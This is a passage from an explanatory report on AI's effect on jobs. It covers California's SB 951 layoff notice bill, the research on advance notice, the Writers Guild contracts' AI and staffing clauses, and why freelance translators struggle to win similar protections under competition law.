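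Reyes argued that without better data, the state can respond to AI job losses only after people have lost their livelihoods. The unions behind the bill wanted reliable local figures to guide policy, and called the bill a small but crucial first step. What We Will, the tech workers' group that helps run the AI Dividend, also supported it. The supporters' best reply to doubts about whether AI caused a layoff is that some employers already say it did. A company that tells investors AI let it cut thousands of jobs can't easily tell the state that the cause is unknowable, and journalists or unions could compare the two statements. But SB 951 doesn't require any official to compare them, and legislators dropped a clause from an earlier version that would have let the state's Labor Commissioner enforce the new notice rules.

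California launched a tracker of unemployment claims in June. It doesn't rely on employers' explanations, so companies can't distort its results by choosing a convenient reason for layoffs, though it also can't establish why any one person lost a job. Padilla (2026) reported in *California launches tool to track whether AI is costing workers jobs* that the first results showed no statewide rise in claims from occupations highly exposed to AI.

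### Does advance notice help people find work?

The committee says that notice gives workers time to look for a job or retrain, but it cites no research. Existing research is moderately encouraging. In a 1990 study of displaced American workers, Paul Swaim and Michael Podgursky found that notice reduced time out of work, mostly by helping people line up a new job before the old one ended. It made little difference to how quickly those who became unemployed found work. The survey data came from before the federal notice law took effect, when employers gave notice voluntarily, so the workers who received it may have had better prospects anyway.

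Many Swedish employees are entitled to a longer notice period once they turn 55. In a paper published in 2025, Jonas Cederlöf, Peter Fredriksson, Arash Nekoei and David Seim compared people laid off just above and just below that age, who should otherwise be much alike. They found that longer notice shortened the time people spent out of work and led to better-paid jobs. Employees produced less after learning that they would have to leave, but the economists estimated that the gains outweighed this loss.

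These studies support the 60 days' notice that Californians already had. SB 951 keeps that period, although its original version would have extended it to 90 days. Any benefit to workers would therefore come from the information about AI. A programmer who learns that a model now does her testing work might train for something else instead of applying for the same job elsewhere. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it. Notice also helps less when an entire occupation is shrinking, because a worker who starts looking early may only take a vacancy that another would have filled.

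Many employers ignore notice laws. In 2003 the GAO estimated that employers had given notice in only about a third of the layoffs and closures that the federal law covered in 2001. Employers may also pay staff for the notice period without asking them to work. This is probably better for a laid-off developer than ordinary notice, since they can spend the two months looking for a job full-time on full pay.

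### The losses that never reach a notice

A company can avoid California's notice law by making several small cuts. It could lay off 40 programmers in January and another 40 in March without giving notice, because neither round reaches the threshold of 50 layoffs in 30 days. A translation agency with 60 employees could dismiss everyone without notice, because the law applies only at 75 or more employees. Employees with less than six months' service don't count towards the total, which leaves out many recent graduates.

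Companies file no notices for programming jobs they cut through attrition, however many they cut. The payroll evidence suggests that most of the harm to young programmers has come from reduced hiring, so even if companies reported honestly, the notices would omit most of it.

The hiring notice that legislators dropped would, in its July form, have applied to employers of any size and to contracting as well as hiring. A publisher that permanently stopped commissioning translators because it used AI would have had to report this. But few companies make such a clear decision. A company that used to hire 20 junior programmers a year and now hires two hasn't stopped hiring them, and an agency that halves a translator's orders is still commissioning work.

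By 1 January 2028, California's employment department must report to the legislature on how AI affects hiring. The report may recommend a public notice for employers that stop hiring because of AI, but GovBuddy's text shows that the department can choose to cover other topics instead.

A simpler approach would be to ask employers what they did and leave out the reason. American employers already report each worker's wages to their state every quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. Adding occupations would show how many new programmers each company hired, and researchers could then compare companies that use AI heavily with companies that don't. Freelance translators would still be missing from these reports. American clients tell the tax authorities how much they pay each freelancer, so a fall in a translator's income from one agency is already on record. But the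 form doesn't show whether the client sent fewer words or paid less per word, and it generally leaves out translators who live and work abroad.

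## The Hollywood writers' contract and the freelance translators it does not reach

California's notice law takes effect only when an employer is already cutting jobs, but Hollywood's screenwriters have a contract that regulates the use of AI in the work itself. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won it from the studios in September 2023, after a 148-day strike. The contract removes most of what a studio could save by having a machine write a draft and paying a person less to fix it, though it doesn't ban AI or guarantee anyone a job. Translation agencies save money in the same way through post-editing, which has already cut many translators' incomes. Translators therefore have good reason to want similar terms, but few are in a position to get them.

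### What the AI clauses require

The contract sets pay and credit for "literary material", which includes scripts, stories and outlines. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that AI doesn't count as a writer, so nothing it produces can be literary material. The definition affects both pay and credit because a writer who reworks an existing screenplay normally earns less than one who starts from scratch, and may have to share the credit.

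The contract's full text, in Los Angeles Times' *What's really inside the Hollywood writers' deal?* (2023), gives the example of a studio that hands a writer an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay at least the minimum for a complete screenplay, plus the supplement for writing one without assigned material. The AI draft can't reduce the writer's credit or remove their "separated rights", which give the creator of an original story a claim on some later uses, such as sequels. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, it may pay the ordinary rewrite minimum, because a person wrote that version. A translator with the same clause would get the full translation rate for correcting machine output.

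The rule covers only AI text that nobody has published or exploited before, so the studios promised not to publish AI text just to avoid paying the full rate.

A studio can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, but it can require software that only checks for plagiarism. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio consents, and the result counts as their own literary material. Studios may refuse, for instance because AI could weaken their copyright, since American law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. Studios therefore have a reason to keep writers that a company ordering a translated dishwasher manual doesn't have.

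Studios must also tell writers when material given to them contains AI text. The contract left open whether anyone may train AI on writers' scripts, and both sides reserved their rights. Each studio agreed to discuss its use of AI with the guild at least twice a year if the guild asks.

### Minimum sizes for writers' rooms

Most American series employ a group of writers, known as a writers' room. WGA's summary of the 2023 contract sets these minimums once a studio has ordered a series:

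| Episodes ordered | Minimum writers | Of whom writer-producers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 3 | 3 |
| 7 to 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 13 or more | 6 | 3 |

The minimums don't apply if one person writes every episode. Writer-producers are the more experienced writers, so a season of eight episodes leaves at least two places that beginners could fill, and a season of six leaves none. If a studio brings three writers together before ordering a series, it must employ at least three writer-producers for ten consecutive weeks.

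The staffing minimums protect jobs most directly. The pay rules stop a studio from paying writers less because it uses AI, but under those rules alone, a studio could still replace a room of eight writers with three working with AI. The minimums limit how far a studio can cut the room.

### The 2026 contract

Members approved the next contract in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA (2026). It runs until May 2030. Most minimum rates rise by a total of about 11% over four years, compared with 13% over the three years of the previous contract.

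The 2026 contract keeps the earlier AI protections and adds one on training. Under the text published by the WGA, a studio must notify the guild if it licenses scripts, for payment, to an outside company to train a commercial AI system open to the public. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". Writers have no right to refuse the licence or to receive a share of the payment. The clause also doesn't require notice when a studio trains its own model.

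The guild put more of its bargaining effort into health insurance. According to WGA's summary of the new terms, the fall in jobs had strained the health fund because fewer people were paying in and more were drawing on coverage earned in better years. The studios agreed to contribute an extra $280 million over the contract. Even so, coverage still depends on earnings, so writers can lose it as work disappears. From July 2027 they will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify, up from $46,759 in the year from July 2025.

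### Fewer series, fewer jobs

Writing jobs have fallen steeply since 2023, mostly because studios are making fewer series. WGA's employment figures show 3,138 writing jobs on 362 series in the 2022–23 season, and 1,819 jobs on 228 series the season after. The average fell only from 8.67 jobs per series to 7.98, so the loss divides as follows:

loss from fewer series = (362 − 228) × 8.67 ≈ 1,162 jobs

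loss from fewer jobs per series = 228 × (8.67 − 7.98) ≈ 157 jobs

The drop in the number of series therefore accounts for about 88% of the loss. The decline also began before the contract. The president of the guild's western branch told Michigan Public (2024) that streaming companies had started to cut back in 2022, after Netflix lost subscribers. In a wider count by Ampere Analysis, cited in MediaPost's *TV Jobs Have Fallen By Nearly Half*, the number of scripted American series fell by another 24% in 2024.

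Writers' earnings are a poor guide to the contract's effect because writers were on strike for nearly five months of 2023. Earnings fell by about 32% that year, to $1.29 billion, according to TheWrap's *Writers’ Earnings Plunged 32% After WGA Strike, Decline of ‘Peak TV’*. There has been no full recovery since. In 2025, 27% fewer members of the guild's western branch reported any earnings than at the 2022 peak, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, a summary of a Deadline report.

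These figures can't show whether the room minimums saved jobs. The minimums apply only to seasons whose first episode was written after 1 December 2023, which excludes many of the series in the 2023–24 count. The average series already had more than six writing jobs, the highest minimum in the contract. The rule probably changes only the smallest rooms, where studios had been cutting costs most.

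Jobs at the most junior levels fell by 46% and those at the most senior levels by 40%, a much smaller gap than the one between young and experienced workers in software.

The pattern is different for films, which have no minimum number of writers. Studios released 197 films under the contract in 2024, almost the same as in 2022, but the number of screenwriters with work in the first nine months of the year fell by 15%. Their total earnings fell by only 6%, so the average working screenwriter earned about 10% more. A film can reach cinemas years after its writer finishes the script, so the number of releases in 2024 is a poor measure of how many scripts studios ordered that year. The figures are therefore weak evidence that AI allowed fewer writers to produce as many films.

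The guild's magazine, Written By, reported in 2025 that the guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence of AI-written scripts or of writers being assigned AI material. The guild's list of its actions on AI, updated in November 2026, contains lobbying and court briefs but no case against a studio for breaking the AI clauses. The clauses may have deterred the studios, or the studios may not have wanted AI scripts anyway. A studio that broke the disclosure rule might also go undetected, because a writer can't reliably tell whether a machine wrote an outline.

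The contract also can't make a studio order a series, and its AI clauses would not help writers if a merger reduced output or pay. Techdirt reported that the guild went to court in July 2026 over Paramount's merger with Warner Bros., arguing that the combined company would cut both.

### Why translators can't copy it

Screenwriters move between projects with gaps in between, much like freelancers. But the studios hire them as employees for each project, so American labour law lets them bargain and strike together. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers negotiates for the major studios as a group, much as the dock employers' associations do for the ports.

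Freelance translators don't have the right to bargain collectively, because antitrust law treats them as businesses. In 1997, the US Federal Trade Commission ruled that the International Association of Conference Interpreters had illegally fixed prices by setting minimum daily fees. A translators' association that announced a minimum rate for post-editing would risk a similar ruling.

Making freelancers employees would solve the legal problem, but many translators don't want that. In 2019 California passed a law, AB 5, that presumed most freelancers to be employees. Translators and interpreters complained that agencies in other states had stopped sending them work to avoid the cost. They campaigned for an exemption, which the legislature granted in 2020 to freelance translators and many interpreters. The episode also suggests that when one state raises the cost of hiring translators who work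 online, agencies may send the work elsewhere.

Even without these legal obstacles, translators would have trouble finding anyone to bargain with. Their clients include thousands of agencies, publishers, manufacturers and law firms, and no association represents them all. If translators refuse work, any of these clients can send it abroad.

### The European Commission's guidelines

In September 2022 the European Commission tried to remove a legal obstacle to collective bargaining by the solo self-employed, meaning freelancers without employees. Its guidelines explain when they can negotiate pay and conditions together without breaking EU competition law.

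Some freelancers resemble employees so closely that the ban on price agreements doesn't apply to their collective agreements. They include people who earn at least half of their work income from one client, people who work side by side with a client's employees on the same tasks, and people who work through digital labour platforms. A translator who earns €22,000 of a €40,000 income from one agency qualifies under the first category, since that is 55% of the total. Spain's protection for dependent freelancers requires 75% from one client. The platform category could matter because agencies increasingly assign post-editing through online systems, though an agency might dispute that its system meets the Commission's definition of a platform.

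For other freelancers, the Commission promises only that it will not intervene against their collective agreements when the client is much stronger than they are. It generally assumes a client is much stronger if it has at least ten staff or a yearly turnover above €2 million. A translator who earns 20% of their income from each of five agencies could therefore join others in negotiating with a large agency, but probably not with a two-person one. The promise does not bind national courts, so an agency might still challenge the agreement there.

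The guidelines let translators negotiate but don't oblige a client to take part. They also don't protect a price list that translators draw up by themselves, because that isn't an agreement with a client. These limits may explain why the guidelines have so far led to no prominent collective agreement for commercial translators. Irish law helps translators even less. In 2017 Ireland exempted voice-over actors, session musicians and freelance journalists from its ban on price agreements, but not translators.

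Literary translators have a better route, because copyright law treats them as authors. The guidelines accept collective agreements that authors make under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which entitles them to appropriate and proportionate pay. In 2014, German literary translators used national copyright law to agree joint pay rules with a few publishers, including Carl Hanser, but most German publishers didn't sign.

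### The EU's own translators

The translators with the strongest job protection in Europe work for the European Union. Most are permanent civil servants, and the Commission has reduced their numbers by leaving posts empty, much as New York's newspapers did with the typesetters whose jobs they had guaranteed.

Politico reported in 2023 that the Commission's translation department had shrunk from about 2,450 staff in 2013 to around 2,000, including managers and support staff. The department shrank by 18%, or 2% a year, which is half the rate at which New York's transit workforce shrank in the late 1950s. At 2% a year, the department would take 34 years to halve. Its output meanwhile grew from about 2 million pages a year to roughly 2.5 million.

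Machine translation, which the department's staff use every day, is only part of the explanation. EU governments also agreed in 2013 to cut staff across the institutions by 5%, and the department sends a substantial share of its pages to outside contractors, who have no such protection and bear much of the risk. Young linguists now have fewer permanent posts to apply for.

Unlike a freelancer, a staff translator who post-edits still draws full pay, even if the machine has done half the work.

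### What translators' associations ask for

Since they can't bargain for a contract like the screenwriters', translators' associations mostly ask governments, publishers and public funders for similar rules.

Freelance translators want to be told when they are correcting machine output, and they want readers to be told when a machine translated a book. The Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning showed why this matters in late 2024, when it said it would use AI to translate a small number of commercial novels. It promised to ask the authors for permission, but translators had no say, even though their published work had helped train such systems.

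CEATL, a federation of European literary translators' associations, wants AI companies to get translators' consent and pay them before training on their work. This would help literary translators more than commercial ones, who often sign their rights over to the client. Screenwriters have the same problem, because the studios own most of their scripts. The EU's staff translators don't own their work either, and since 2007 the Commission has published millions of their translated sentences for anyone to use, including developers of translation software.

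The amounts would probably be modest. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 a book before legal costs. A translator who received half the amount for one book would get a one-time payment equal to 2.5% of the median American translator's yearly wage.

Better pay for post-editing would matter more to most translators' incomes. AudioVisual Translators Europe, which represents subtitlers' associations, has called for fair post-editing rates. Some translators would prefer to charge by the hour, so that they don't lose money when the machine's draft is bad. Public funders can set minimum rates without breaking competition law, because they are only attaching a condition to their own money. France's national book centre has long required publishers that want a subsidy to pay translators a minimum rate per page. CEATL also wants public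 funding to go only to human translations.

Associations also want public bodies to stop awarding translation contracts to the cheapest bidder. EU law already lets member states forbid awards based on price alone.

### Would such rules raise prices or move the work?

The usual objection is that higher rates lead clients to order less or go elsewhere. Suppose a rule raised the post-editing rate from 5 to 7 cents a word:

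income = rate × words ordered

A translator who corrected 800,000 words a year at 5 cents a word earned $40,000. At 7 cents, the translator needs about 571,000 words to earn the same, so the rule raises income as long as orders fall by less than 29%. Orders might fall by much less for a novel or a drug leaflet, where mistakes are embarrassing or dangerous. For product descriptions in an online shop, a client could easily publish the machine translation without paying anyone to correct it.

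Screenwriters face this problem less because their pay is a small part of a series' budget. Under the 2023 rates, an extra writer-producer for ten weeks cost a studio at least $94,760. That is about 0.2% of a $40 million season budget, too little to decide whether the series gets made. A translator's fee is often most of the price of a translation, so clients notice any increase.

The objection is much weaker against disclosure. A label costs almost nothing, and if the law applies to every book sold in a country, a publisher can't avoid it by hiring a translator abroad. A label may also let human translators charge more if readers care how a book was translated, and it would do little harm if they don't.

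Public purchasing rules are harder to escape than a general minimum rate, because the government is the client. A health service can require a qualified translator to check every consent form and pay properly for the work. But if the rate per word rises by 40% and the translation budget stays the same, the service can pay for 29% fewer words, and some patients will get an unchecked machine translation or none. The extra money is probably worth finding for consent forms, but it would be harder to justify for parking notices.
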